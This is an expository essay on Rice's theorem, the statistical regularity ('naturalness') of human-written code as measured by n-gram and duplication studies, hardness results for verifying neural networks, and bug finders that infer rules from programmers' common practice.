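# The statistical regularity of human-written code, and whether trained neural networks have anything like it

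## Why program analysis works although no general method can exist

Program analysis is the use of software to establish facts about other software, such as whether a program can crash, whether it always finishes, or whether an attacker can make it leak data. A large part of the field is static analysis, which *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (Horváth, Kovács and colleagues, 2024) defines as the automated analysis of a program without executing it. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, do it constantly, and software companies run separate analysers to catch bugs before users do. Tools that try to prove programs correct also compete in an annual contest. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers its fifteenth edition, the largest comparison of such tools to date.

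A theorem of 1953 rules out any general method for program analysis, yet analysers succeed in practice. One proposed explanation is that programmers write repetitive, conventional code. Researchers use the term "naturalness" for the degree to which code is repetitive and predictable to a statistical model trained on similar code. If analysers work because human code is natural in this sense, they may not work as well on programs that no human wrote. This concern is most pressing for trained neural networks, because people now want to inspect them for unwanted behaviour.

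### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, named after the logician Henry Gordon Rice, is about what a program does, not how its text looks. For example, it applies to whether a program returns the square of its input, but not to whether the program contains a loop, which is a property of the text and easy to check. A behavioural property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for every non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time for every program, whether the program has that property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

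The proof leans on an older result, the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Now suppose somebody had a perfect detector of squaring programs, and wanted to know whether some program A stops on input i. They could write this:

```
def T(n):
    A(i)            # may run forever
    return n * n
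```

If A stops on i, T goes on to its second line and computes squares. If A runs forever, T never reaches that line and computes nothing. A perfect detector could therefore be used on the text of T to determine whether A halts on i. No algorithm can do that in general, so no perfect detector exists. The same argument applies to other properties, such as computing a payroll or never deleting a file, though it may need a small adjustment when a program that runs forever would already have the property.

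### What the theorem leaves open

People can easily read too much into Rice's theorem, as a dispute about AI safety shows. In a widely reported paper, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine. Their proof differs from Rice's only in its last step: a program that runs some other program and then calls an unsafe function will call it exactly when the other program halts. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. Rice's theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every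 mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER replied that designers could build a machine that doesn't do this, and that a system running programs at random would hardly count as superintelligent. CSER seems clearly right about the theorem. But its reply also relies on people being able to write code that is transparent and easy to verify, and nobody makes neural networks that way. CSER also concedes that a system the theorem doesn't cover can still be too complicated to predict in practice.

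Besides working on one program at a time, an analyst can restrict which programs are allowed. Many programming languages do this with a type system, a set of rules that a compiler checks before it accepts a program. The rules also exclude some harmless programs. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of a function that applies its argument to itself, and adds that in practice such losses do little to reduce the usefulness of types. An analyst can also ask an easier question, such as whether a program halts within five steps. The LessWrong explainer *Rice's theorem* points out that this is decidable, because one can run the program for five steps and see whether it halts.

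The most common way around this limit is to accept some mistakes. A false positive is a report of an error where there is none, and a false negative is a real error that the analyser misses. Suppose a program sets a variable to 0 if a condition holds and to 1 otherwise, and later divides by that variable only if the condition failed. The division is safe, but an analyser that merges the two cases and records "possibly zero" will report a false positive. An analyser that records zero only when both cases agree avoids this, but it will produce a false negative if a later line divides by the variable regardless of the condition. Following each path through the program separately gets both divisions right, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of branches. Horváth and colleagues remark that it turns out to be manageable, even on industrial code.

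Mistakes in program analysis still have consequences. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) argues that security is a claim about everything a program could do, so nobody can be sure how much an analysis's shortcuts affect its result. It also argues that a developer who receives too many false positives may overlook the one real flaw.

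Finally, an analyser can leave some programs undecided. Moshe Vardi's 2011 editorial in Communications of the ACM describes Terminator, a tool that tries to prove that programs finish. The usual method is to find a quantity that decreases on every pass through a loop and cannot fall below zero. The search for such a quantity may never end, so Terminator does not solve the halting problem, but it handled many real programs and found subtle errors in Microsoft software.

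None of this explains why program analysis works in practice. Rice's theorem allows useful analysers but gives no reason to expect them, since a useless tool that answered "don't know" to every question would also be consistent with it. The exponential path-following described above could just as easily have been impractical.

### The explanation from regular code

Vardi's editorial contains a short version of the proposed answer. Most real programs that finish do so for simple reasons, because programmers "almost never conceive of very deep and sophisticated reasons for termination". Spelled out and widened beyond termination, the explanation has four premises:

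1. Code that people write is regular: much less varied than the programming language allows.
2. The regularity reflects what programmers intend, since they choose familiar forms to express familiar purposes.
3. Analysers exploit the regularity, whether or not their designers set out to.
4. An analyser's success therefore depends on the kind of program it meets in practice, and should suffer when that kind changes.

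The regularity of human-written code is the best documented part of the explanation. Hindle and colleagues proposed in *On the Naturalness of Software* that programming languages are complex and flexible in theory, but the programs real people write are mostly simple and rather repetitive. They tested this with language models, which use probabilities estimated from a large body of existing text to assign a probability to any sequence of tokens. A token is the smallest meaningful piece of a text, such as a name, an operator or a bracket in code. Given the start of a loop that counts to ten, a good model puts most of its probability on the few tokens that nearly always come next. Judged by the probabilities the models assigned, Java was more predictable than English.

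Predictability alone is weak evidence of intention, because a language with few keywords and rigid punctuation would look repetitive whatever its users had in mind. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, conjecture that syntax only partly explains the repetition in code. They suggest that people also prefer forms that both writer and reader already know, because reading and writing code takes a lot of mental effort. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, similarly argue that a program is written for human readers as well as for a computer, and that experienced readers understand conventional code more easily. Names and layout generally don't affect what a program does, so any conventions they follow are presumably there for the reader.

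Horváth and colleagues observe from experience that code with tangled dependencies is rare, because programmers find it hard to understand and avoid it as bad practice. Such code is also where an analyser's approximations would break down. This link between what is hard for people to read and what is hard for a tool to analyse is plausible, but it need not always hold. The Collatz procedure, which Vardi mentions as an exception, halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it gets to 1. The code is an ordinary loop of a few lines, and a language model would predict almost all of it easily. Yet mathematicians tried for decades without success to determine whether it always stops. So code can be natural token by token and still behave in a way that no analyser can handle. The explanation from Horváth and colleagues therefore needs regularity in the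 reasons why programs work, and regular text is at best a sign of that.

Analysers can exploit regularity in different ways. Some bug finders explicitly infer a program's rules from common practice and report the exceptions. Allamanis and colleagues want tool-builders to go further and design for the common case, so that a tool does well on most programs instead of guarding against the worst case. Terminator looks for termination arguments of manageable form. It uses no statistics of code, but it does well because programmers tend to write loops that have such arguments.

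Other explanations for why program analysis works depend little or not at all on statistical regularity. Programmers divide software into modules that a tool can examine one at a time, and many of the rules worth checking are known in advance, such as "never dereference a null pointer" (never follow a reference that points to nothing).

### Trained networks as programs

A neural network is an unusual kind of program. In the simplest sort, the feed-forward network, numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of units that all do the same small calculation. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A popular choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from more or less random values and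 adjusting them in many small steps to improve the network's outputs on a large set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine what the network does, much as source code determines what an ordinary program does. The activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on a particular input, correspond to the contents of a program's variables during a run.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed feed-forward network, because the network has no loops and always finishes. Each ReLU unit is either on (passing its number through) or off (giving zero). Once the on-off pattern of all the units is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, which standard methods analyse quickly. With N units there are at most 2^N patterns, so a tool could in principle check them all and determine with certainty whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output.

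Checking every combination of active and inactive units in a network is possible only in principle, because N units have 2^N combinations, an astronomically large number even for a few hundred units. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether any input in a given set produces an output in another given set is NP-complete, repairing gaps in a 2017 proof. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The reachability problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, even for networks with a single hidden layer, a single output, and weights and biases that take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

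The problem becomes undecidable again when a network can run without limit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks only four units wide that repeatedly take their own output as input. For a single pass, the problem is NP-complete. For up to T passes, it is NEXP-complete if T is written in binary, since a few digits can then specify an enormous number of passes. This means that it provably can't be solved in polynomial time. With no limit on the passes, it is undecidable, because such a network can simulate any computer program. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, show a similar pattern. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether some input makes a transformer encoder, which reads a whole text and returns a verdict, give a particular output. This is undecidable for idealised encoders.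 It becomes decidable if the text length is bounded or if arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, as it does on real hardware, but it still takes a very large amount of computation.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses results of this kind to argue that no procedure for certifying an AI system as aligned can be sound (it never passes a bad system), complete (it never rejects a good one) and fast all at once. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not, strictly speaking, apply to deployed language models, because their input length is limited and their precision is finite, and that the obstacle is the amount of computation required. The same is true of programs on an ordinary laptop, whose memory is also finite, so networks and code are in much the same position here.

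These hardness results all concern the worst case. They mean that some networks defeat any fast and exact method (assuming, as most experts do, that NP-complete problems have no fast solution), but they leave open whether training produces such networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that noise in the weights is not enough to rule out hard cases, even though such cases might seem to require improbably precise weights. The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network whose safe and unsafe versions differ by a margin proportional to m. Random noise on every weight also shifts the output roughly in proportion to m, but if the noise is low enough, the shift stays below the margin and the right answer survives with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show that typical trained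 networks are hard to verify. If they are easier than the worst case, the reason must be some structure other than noise.

Tools for verifying neural networks make the same compromises as tools for code. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150 points, and a timeout or an "unknown" scored zero. A typical task was to prove that no small change to one particular image would alter the label a classifier gives it. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Such a task has an exact specification, but an auditor (a person or tool that inspects a trained network for unwanted behaviour or aims) often has none.

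Program analysts also faced a very hard worst case, but found that the programs people actually write are easier to analyze. The proposed explanation is that programmers write code for other people to read. Weights have no author in that sense, and ordinary training rewards a network for its outputs, however obscure the weights that produce them. Do trained weights still have regularities, and are those tied closely enough to what the network does for an auditor to rely on them?

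## Measurements of how repetitive human code is

Researchers have measured the regularity of human code mainly by counting how often fragments recur across programs, or by training a language model on one body of code and testing how well it predicts another. Both kinds of study find that short stretches of code are very repetitive. Researchers still disagree about how much of this repetition comes from programmers' choices and how much is just punctuation.

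### N-gram models and cross-entropy

A language model can calculate the probability of a sequence of tokens a1, a2, …, am one token at a time, by multiplying the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

```
p(a1 … am) = p(a1) · p(a2 | a1) · p(a3 | a1 a2) · … · p(am | a1 … am−1)
```

Nobody can estimate the later factors by counting, because almost any long run of tokens is new. An n-gram model therefore ignores everything except the previous n−1 tokens. A 3-gram or "trigram" model predicts each token from the two before it, and a 4-gram model from the three before it. The estimates are simple frequencies in a training corpus, where the asterisk stands for any token:

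```
p(a4 | a1 a2 a3) = count(a1 a2 a3 a4) / count(a1 a2 a3 *)
```

Even short sequences of tokens can be too rare for counting to give a reliable estimate of their probability. *On the Naturalness of Software* points out that a trigram model with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has 10^12 probabilities to estimate, while even the biggest software systems contain only about 10^8 tokens. With counting alone, any trigram missing from the training corpus would get a probability of zero, and so would any program containing it. Smoothing methods avoid this by reserving a little probability for unseen sequences, often using the probabilities of shorter sequences to estimate it.

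Cross-entropy is the standard score for such a model. It is the average surprise per token, where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

```
H = −(1/m) · Σ log2 p(ai | the n−1 tokens before ai)
```

Suppose a trigram model reads the line `return x + 1;`, which has five tokens, and assigns these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
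| `return` | 1/16 | 4 |
| `x` | 1/32 | 5 |
| `+` | 1/8 | 3 |
| `1` | 1/4 | 2 |
| `;` | 1/2 | 1 |

The surprises add up to 15 bits, so the cross-entropy is 15/5 = 3 bits per token. The perplexity is 2^3 = 8, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The model gives the semicolon a probability of only 1/2 because it bases its prediction on `+ 1` alone, and a closing bracket could follow that just as well. The semicolon is still the easiest token on the line to predict, so leaving it out raises the average to 14/4 = 3.5 bits and the perplexity to about 11. The average also rises when researchers remove the punctuation from real programs.

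Cross-entropy depends on both the text and the model. A high value may only mean that the model missed patterns a better one would find. A low value is more informative, because the regularity must be real if the test text was not in the training corpus.

### How often fragments recur

Before anyone applied language models to code in this way, Gabel and Su took a simpler approach in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (2010) and looked for repeated fragments. They begin by imagining a programmer whose keyboard is broken, so the only way to write a program is to copy and paste pieces of existing code. They then ask how much of the program the programmer could complete.

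To answer this, they collected about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, totaling 420 million lines. They took every run of a given length, say 20 consecutive tokens, in each project and looked for the same run in the other projects. A token counted as redundant if at least one run containing it appeared in another project. They did this once with the exact text and once after replacing the names of variables and functions with neutral labels, so that `path[dlen]` and `name[pos]` would match.

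To exclude trivial repetition, they also skipped the standard lines at the top of each file that load libraries, ignored C and C++ header files, and didn't allow matches between identical files or files with the same name. The table gives the percentage of the median project that is redundant, first for exact matches and then with names replaced. A line of code averages about seven tokens.

| Length of fragment | C | C++ | Java |
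|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 63.3 / 98.3 | 54.5 / 97.9 | 69.5 / 98.2 |
| 20 tokens | 7.8 / 59.5 | 3.2 / 48.1 | 9.6 / 72.2 |
| 35 tokens | 4.1 / 14.8 | 0.9 / 9.8 | 3.9 / 23.0 |
| 77 tokens | 2.0 / 4.5 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 4.9 |

The six-token figures are not very surprising, because the grammar allows only so many arrangements of six tokens. The figures for 20 tokens, or about three lines, are more impressive. Exact repetition is rare at that length, but between half and three quarters of a typical project already exists somewhere else once names are replaced, so most of the novelty at this scale is in the names. Also allowing one mismatched token raises the figure for Java from 72% to 88%.

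Copying does not seem to explain this. Gabel and Su argue that deliberate copies would mostly match exactly, and exact matches are few. The two figures are close only for long fragments, where copying is the most likely cause of any match. The large gap at 20 tokens therefore suggests that programmers independently write code in the same forms. Gabel and Su acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, since people can also copy a fragment and then rename everything in it.

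Nearly all code sequences of 77 tokens, or roughly eleven lines, are unique. Programs combine familiar short pieces in new ways, so a tool that relies on familiarity has to look for it a few lines at a time. Two specialised projects, a linear algebra library and a program for stitching panoramic photos, were less redundant than the rest. A text editor had the most redundancy at long lengths, but a program generator had produced over half of its source code.

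### Java against English

Two years later, in *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle and colleagues used n-gram models to compare code with English. The code came from ten Java projects with the comments removed, ranging from 247,000 tokens (the logging library Log4J) to 6.8 million (the programming environment Eclipse). The English came from two standard collections, the Brown corpus and a selection from Project Gutenberg, which together had 3.8 million tokens. For each corpus, they trained a model on a random 90% of the lines and tested it on the other 10%, then averaged the results over ten such splits.

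If every distinct token in a Java project were equally common, the cross-entropy would be 13 to 17 bits. Measured cross-entropy for English fell from about 10 bits with a model that used only single-word frequencies to just under 8 bits with longer contexts. Java followed a curve of the same shape, which levelled off once the model used two or three preceding tokens. It typically reached 3 to 4 bits, and some projects fell below 2. In terms of perplexity, predicting the next token was as hard as choosing among nearly 256 equally likely words in English, 8 to 16 tokens in a typical Java project, and fewer than 4 in the most regular ones.

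To check whether Java code is more regular than English only because Java has a stricter grammar, Hindle and colleagues trained a trigram model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. Every project was easier to predict from its own code than from any other project's, even though the ten included two versions of the same tool, Maven 2 and Maven 3. All ten projects share Java's grammar, so the difference must come from something else, such as each project's own vocabulary and habits. But the test doesn't measure how much of the overall regularity is due to grammar, because grammar makes code easier to predict both within and across projects.

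A similar test used C code from 593 packages of the Ubuntu operating system, sorted into ten application domains such as mail, graphics and networking. Cross-entropy was 3 to 4.5 bits within a domain and typically 5 to 5.5 bits between domains. Hindle and colleagues conclude that domains have regularities of their own, which may be right. But the within-domain test took its training and test lines from the same packages, so some of the difference must come from the habits of individual projects, which the Java test had already found.

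They also built a tool that suggests the next token to a programmer, a more practical test of whether the regularity is useful. They set aside 40 files from each of five Java projects, trained a trigram model on the rest, and merged its suggestions with those of Eclipse, which rely on the rules of Java. With six suggestions shown, the combination correctly suggested 33% to 67% more short tokens (up to six characters) than Eclipse alone, and 3% to 16% more long ones. About half of the model's correct suggestions were names particular to the project rather than Java keywords.

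### Local repetition and idioms

An ordinary n-gram model treats a corpus as one big pool, but code is also repetitive within a single file. Suppose a programmer introduces a variable called `retryLimit`. The name may not exist anywhere in the training corpus, so the model gives it almost no chance, yet it may appear ten times on the next page. In 2014 Tu and colleagues proposed a "cache" model to capture this. It combines the usual n-gram probability with a second one that it calculates only from recent nearby code:

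```
p(token | context) = λ · p_ngram(token | context) + (1 − λ) · p_cache(token | context)
```

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. *On the “naturalness” of buggy code* (2016) explains that the corpus-wide estimate gets most of the weight when the context has occurred only a few times nearby, and that the weight shifts to the local estimate as the context becomes more frequent there.

Casalnuovo and colleagues tested the cache on five programming languages and three human languages. It lowered cross-entropy by about 1.2 bits per token for Java and 2 bits for Clojure, with the other programming languages in between. It lowered cross-entropy by only about half a bit for German and Spanish, and raised it slightly for English. The researchers attribute the difference to vocabulary. New words become rarer as an English text grows, whereas programmers invent new names in almost every file and use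 them repeatedly.

Local repetition has a large enough effect to change how models rank. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, found that n-gram models carefully adapted to code could outperform the recurrent neural networks of the time. Modern language models are much stronger than either, so these cross-entropy figures probably all understate how predictable code is.

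Another kind of repetition is hard to see in sequences of tokens. Programmers use the word "idioms" for code patterns that recur across programs and serve a recognisable purpose, such as opening, reading and closing a file. Allamanis and Sutton's 2014 paper *Mining Idioms from Source Code* presented a method for finding idioms automatically. The method searches for recurring pieces of syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure, and leaves gaps where the details vary. For example, a loop can count as one idiom whatever its body does.

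*Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (Rahman, 2018) gives an example of repetition that a token model misses. In the database Neo4j, one piece of code prints a table of throughput reports and another copies a table of client sessions. Both loop through the table and use each entry's key and value. Their text looks quite different, and each takes over 30 tokens, but they have the same graph of which operation feeds into which. That graph has only four nodes: the loop and the calls that fetch the entries, the key and the value. It occurs in more than 20 other parts of Neo4j.

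Rahman then counted such graphs in a large collection of Java projects. The most common fifth of four-node graphs accounted for 72% of all occurrences, compared with 51% for the most common fifth of four-token sequences. Some of this difference arises because the graphs leave out variable names, so each one matches more code than text that includes them. Still, the graphs seem more relevant to program analysis than the text, because they record where a value comes from and where it goes, which analysis usually depends on.

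### How much of the effect is punctuation

In *Natural Software Revisited*, Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019) challenged the claim that code is far more predictable than English. They argued that most of the difference comes from tokens that the language more or less forces on the programmer. In Java, for instance, an opening bracket always follows `while`, so a model can predict that bracket by learning Java's syntax, without learning anything about how programmers write.

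Rahman's thesis gives the detailed figures from an earlier version of the study, which covers 134 popular projects in seven languages, with more than 20 million tokens per language. Separators (such as brackets and semicolons), keywords and operators make up 59% of tokens in Java. The share ranges from 41% in Ruby to 61% in C#. The second token is a separator in 40% of two-token sequences, so a tool that suggests the next token would often suggest something trivial.

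Removing all these tokens roughly doubled the cross-entropy of Java for models with long contexts. Books from Project Gutenberg needed 2.9 times as many bits per token as Java before the removal, but only 1.5 times as many afterwards. Rahman considered Gutenberg an unfair comparison, since it mixes centuries of authors and subjects, and added 200,000 answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. With their code samples taken out, these answers needed only 1.2 times as many bits per token as Java without its syntax tokens. In other languages, removing syntax tokens raised cross-entropy by about 90% for C and Python but by only 11% for Scala.

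Casalnuovo and colleagues ran what looks like the same experiment and got the opposite result. They removed keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and function words and punctuation from English, leaving mostly names and content words. The typical gap between Java and English grew from about 3 to 5.5 bits per token with a trigram model, and from 5.4 to 7.4 with the cache model. The gap also widened for C, Clojure, Ruby and Haskell.

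The most likely reason the two results differ is the treatment of English. Before measuring the Stack Overflow text, Rahman removed common words and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "loops", "looped" and "looping" would all become "loop". This makes English look more repetitive, and the names in code were not stemmed. Rahman's ratios also imply that the Gutenberg text was about equally hard to predict in both comparisons, as if only the code had lost its easily predicted tokens. Casalnuovo and colleagues removed such tokens from both code and English, which seems the fairer comparison.

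The choice of English text also matters. Stack Overflow answers are technical writing about a narrow subject, so if they are repetitive too, that doesn't much weaken the case for the naturalness of code.

But in another experiment by Casalnuovo and colleagues, grammar seemed to account for much of the difference in predictability between Java and English. They took English sentences whose full grammatical structure linguists had drawn up, produced comparable structures for Java, and gave these to the models along with the words. A recurrent neural network could then use the structure around each word to predict it. Without the structures, Java was typically 3.4 to 4 bits per token more predictable than English. With them, the gap was 0.6 to 0.7 bits. In the larger of two such networks, the grammar completely determined 23% of the tokens in Java and 5% in English.

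So most of the raw difference disappears once the model is given the structure. This probably overstates the role of grammar, though, because the structure also includes the writer's choices. Java lets a programmer use a loop or a chain of function calls for the same task, and in the experiment the model is given that choice instead of having to predict it. The experiment therefore measures only how predictable the words are once the structure is set.

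These results make the contrast between 8 bits for English and 2 for code a poor measure of programmers' habits, since brackets and semicolons account for much of it. Still, in every comparison, code without its syntax tokens was at least slightly more predictable than English. Names from Java's standard library, such as those for reading files, were even more predictable. Rahman found that Java code without syntax tokens had about 30% higher cross-entropy than these names alone. Most programs use a library in the same few ways, whatever their purpose.

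Duplicate files can also inflate results. *DéjàVu* (Lopes and colleagues, 2017) examined 4.5 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, excluding "forks", which are project copies that the site labels as such. The projects held 482 million files in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, but only 85 million were distinct, so about 82% were surplus copies. If one copy of a file is in the training data and another is in the test data, a model can score well from memory alone. Sampling GitHub without removing duplicates will therefore make code seem more predictable than it is.

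The main results on repetition don't seem to depend on duplicated files. Gabel and Su blocked matches between identical files, and their strictest filter removed less than 1% of the corpus for any one project. Casalnuovo and colleagues picked popular projects with different purposes for Java, C and Ruby. For Haskell and Clojure, where they needed hundreds of smaller projects, they dropped any that shared more than 10% of their file and folder names with another.

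### Why programmers write this way

If programmers choose some of this repetition, Casalnuovo and colleagues think they do so both to save mental effort and to prevent misunderstandings. Other people have to maintain a program for years, and a maintainer who misreads it can break something important. These motives can't be determined from a corpus of programs alone, so the researchers looked for the same behaviour in English written under similar pressure.

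One test used two collections of essays by people learning English, the first mainly by Korean students answering 20 set questions and the second by Chinese students writing on around a thousand topics. Another test used technical and instructional English: NASA directives, the federal laws of the United States, and cooking recipes. The works of Shakespeare and 20 science fiction novels served as a control for narrow subject matter. The table shows, in bits per token for a recurrent neural network, how much more predictable each kind of text was than the Brown corpus of general English and how much less predictable it was than Java.

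| Text | More predictable than general English by | Less predictable than Java by |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| US federal law | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Learners' essays (mainly Korean) | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Learners' essays (Chinese) | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| NASA directives | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Shakespeare | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Science fiction | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Programmers' commit messages | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Most of the table fits the theory. Law and recipes come close to code, literature is far from it, and learners' essays fall in between. The cache model improved the predictability of law by more than one bit, so legal drafters, like programmers, repeat themselves locally. Recipes showed no such effect.

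Commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe each change they make to a program, are an exception and turned out to be about as unpredictable as novels. Casalnuovo and colleagues suspect that programmers don't take much care over them, though they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result. The result counts against the idea that programmers are repetitive writers in general, because the English they write about their code is much less regular than the code itself.

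The evidence from learners is weaker than it looks, because a student with a small vocabulary may repeat a phrase when no other comes to mind, rather than to be understood. An experienced programmer, by contrast, knows several ways to write most things and still picks the usual one. Casalnuovo and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with the theory.

Another weakness is that none of these comparisons hold meaning constant. Code may be repetitive because programs often have to do the same things, and not because programmers prefer certain ways of doing them. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) raises this problem and illustrates it with the phrase "bread and butter", which English speakers prefer to "butter and bread" although the two mean the same. Similarly, a programmer can add one to a counter with `i = i + 1` or `i = 1 + i`. Both do the same thing, but hardly anyone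 writes the second.

The researchers tested this by rewriting expressions from Java and Python projects without changing their meaning. A language model generally gave the programmers' original versions a higher probability than the rewritten ones. Because the model had learned from other programmers' code, this result alone shows little more than that conventions exist. The researchers therefore also asked people to choose between equivalent versions, and the participants' preferences tended to agree with the model's scores.

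This is the most direct evidence that convention, as well as the task, shapes what programmers write. However, it concerns single expressions, so it is only weak evidence about how people organise a whole program. It is also unclear whether programmers repeat certain forms because they like them, or like them because they have seen them so often. The explanation of why program analysis works holds in either case, as long as the habit is stable and widely shared.

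It is less certain whether predictable code is easier to read. Casalnuovo and colleagues cite experiments in which more surprising text in ordinary language took more effort to process, and brain-imaging work suggesting that people understand code partly with the same regions they use for language. But eye-tracking studies show that people read code differently from prose, jumping from a function call to its definition or back to the line that set a variable. A model that predicts tokens from left to right does not imitate this. At the time of their study, Casalnuovo and colleagues knew of no experiment showing that code is harder to read than prose, and they left the link between cross-entropy and confusing code to future work.

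### Predictable code is not necessarily correct

All these studies measure how common a form of code is, but a common form can be wrong. For example, a C program that requests memory should check whether the request succeeded. If most programmers left out this check, a language model trained on their code would predict its absence, and the few programs that included it would have higher cross-entropy. An n-gram model could not detect the mistake, because it never runs the code and has no information about what the code is supposed to do. Finding out whether buggy lines are in fact less predictable than correct ones requires data on real bugs.

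Program analysis needs regular behaviour as well as regular text, and Hindle and colleagues proposed in 2012, as a hypothesis to be explored, that the two go together. Because programs are repetitive, they reasoned, the deeper properties that analysers struggle to compute will usually show up in superficial ways that are cheap to detect. An analyser could then estimate the probability of a fact d, such as "this code can write past the end of a buffer", from easily observed clues e1, …, ek:

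```
p(d | e1 … ek) = p(e1 … ek | d) · p(d) / p(e1 … ek)
```

Here p(d) is how often such errors occur in general, and p(e1 … ek | d) is how often the clues appear when the error is present. The method gives only a probability, so it doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem. It would give wrong answers on programs whose clues are misleading.

Raychev and colleagues found some early support for this idea. They took programs whose variable names had been replaced with meaningless ones and guessed helpful names from simple facts about how data moved through the code. Since programmers name variables after their purpose, the success of these guesses suggests that a variable's purpose can be partly inferred from how the program uses it. Existing code supplied plenty of good names to learn from, but to estimate the probability of a buffer overflow in the same way, someone must first collect many programs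 and mark which contain the error. An analyser can avoid this work by inferring the rules from the code itself, on the assumption that whatever most programmers do is right.

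## Bug finders that infer rules from common practice

The main limitation of a bug finder is often that it lacks the rules to check. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) describe coming to this view after checking operating systems against rules they had written by hand. Simple techniques found plenty of bugs, but the rules were hard to obtain, because in a project like Linux hundreds or thousands of developers make them up as they go and write down almost none of them. So the researchers built tools that infer the rules from the source code.

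Some of these tools look for code that contradicts itself, and others for code that departs from what the rest of the program does. Only the second method needs code to be repetitive, so the two provide very different evidence for the idea that program analysis works because code is natural.

### Templates and beliefs

Each checker starts from a rule template, a sentence with gaps called slots, such as "<a> must be paired with <b>". The researchers write the templates, and the tool searches the program for functions or variables that could fill the slots. For example, `lock` and `unlock` fit the pairing template. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same time, so code that acquires one has to release it later.

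Whether two functions belong together depends on what the programmers intended, which the tool has to infer from their code. Engler and colleagues call such an inferred fact a belief. A MUST belief is one that the programmer has to hold for the code to make sense. For example, a programmer who divides by z must believe that z isn't zero, and one who follows a pointer must believe that it isn't null (that it points to something). A MAY belief is only a guess about what the programmer believes. If a call to `a` comes shortly before a call to `b`, the programmer may believe that the two belong together, or may just have needed both.

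Some MUST beliefs also rely on the assumption that programmers don't write pointless code. A programmer who already knew whether a pointer was null would have no reason to check it, so the check is evidence that the programmer thought the pointer could be either null or non-null.

### Finding bugs from contradictions

A driver in version 2.4.1 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contained this code (slightly shortened):

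```
if (card == NULL) {
    printk("capidrv-%d: ...", card->contrnr);
}
```

The programmer wanted to print an error message if `card` was null. But the message includes a number that the program can only get by dereferencing `card`, so trying to print the message crashes the kernel.

The checker detects this by keeping a belief set for every pointer. The set can be empty, if nothing is known, or it can contain "null", "not null" or both. For `card` it changes like this:

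| Place in the code | Belief set for `card` | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the comparison | null, not null | The check would be pointless otherwise |
| Inside the braces | null | This code runs only if the comparison succeeded |
| At `card->contrnr` | conflict | Following the pointer implies "not null" |
| On the path that skips the braces | not null | The comparison failed |
| After the two paths meet | null, not null | The checker combines the sets from both paths |

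Engler and colleagues call this movement of beliefs through the code propagation. The same bookkeeping catches the reverse mistake, which they found in another driver:

```
info = tty->driver_data;
if (!tty || !info->xmit_buf)
    return 0;
```

The first line dereferences `tty`, and the second checks whether `tty` is null. If it can be null, the first line may crash. If it can't, the check is useless and someone should delete it. The checker can't determine whether `tty` can be null, but it doesn't need to, because the beliefs behind the two lines can't both be right. Programmers had pasted this code into twenty places.

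The checker can also carry beliefs from one function to another. An operating system kernel must never directly follow a pointer from an ordinary program, because a malicious program could use it to crash or take over the machine. The kernel has special routines for copying data from such pointers safely, but nothing in its source code reliably marks which pointers are dangerous, so the checker infers this from how they are used. A programmer who follows a pointer directly must believe it is safe, and one who passes it to a copying routine must believe it is dangerous. If the code implies both beliefs about the same pointer, it contains an error.

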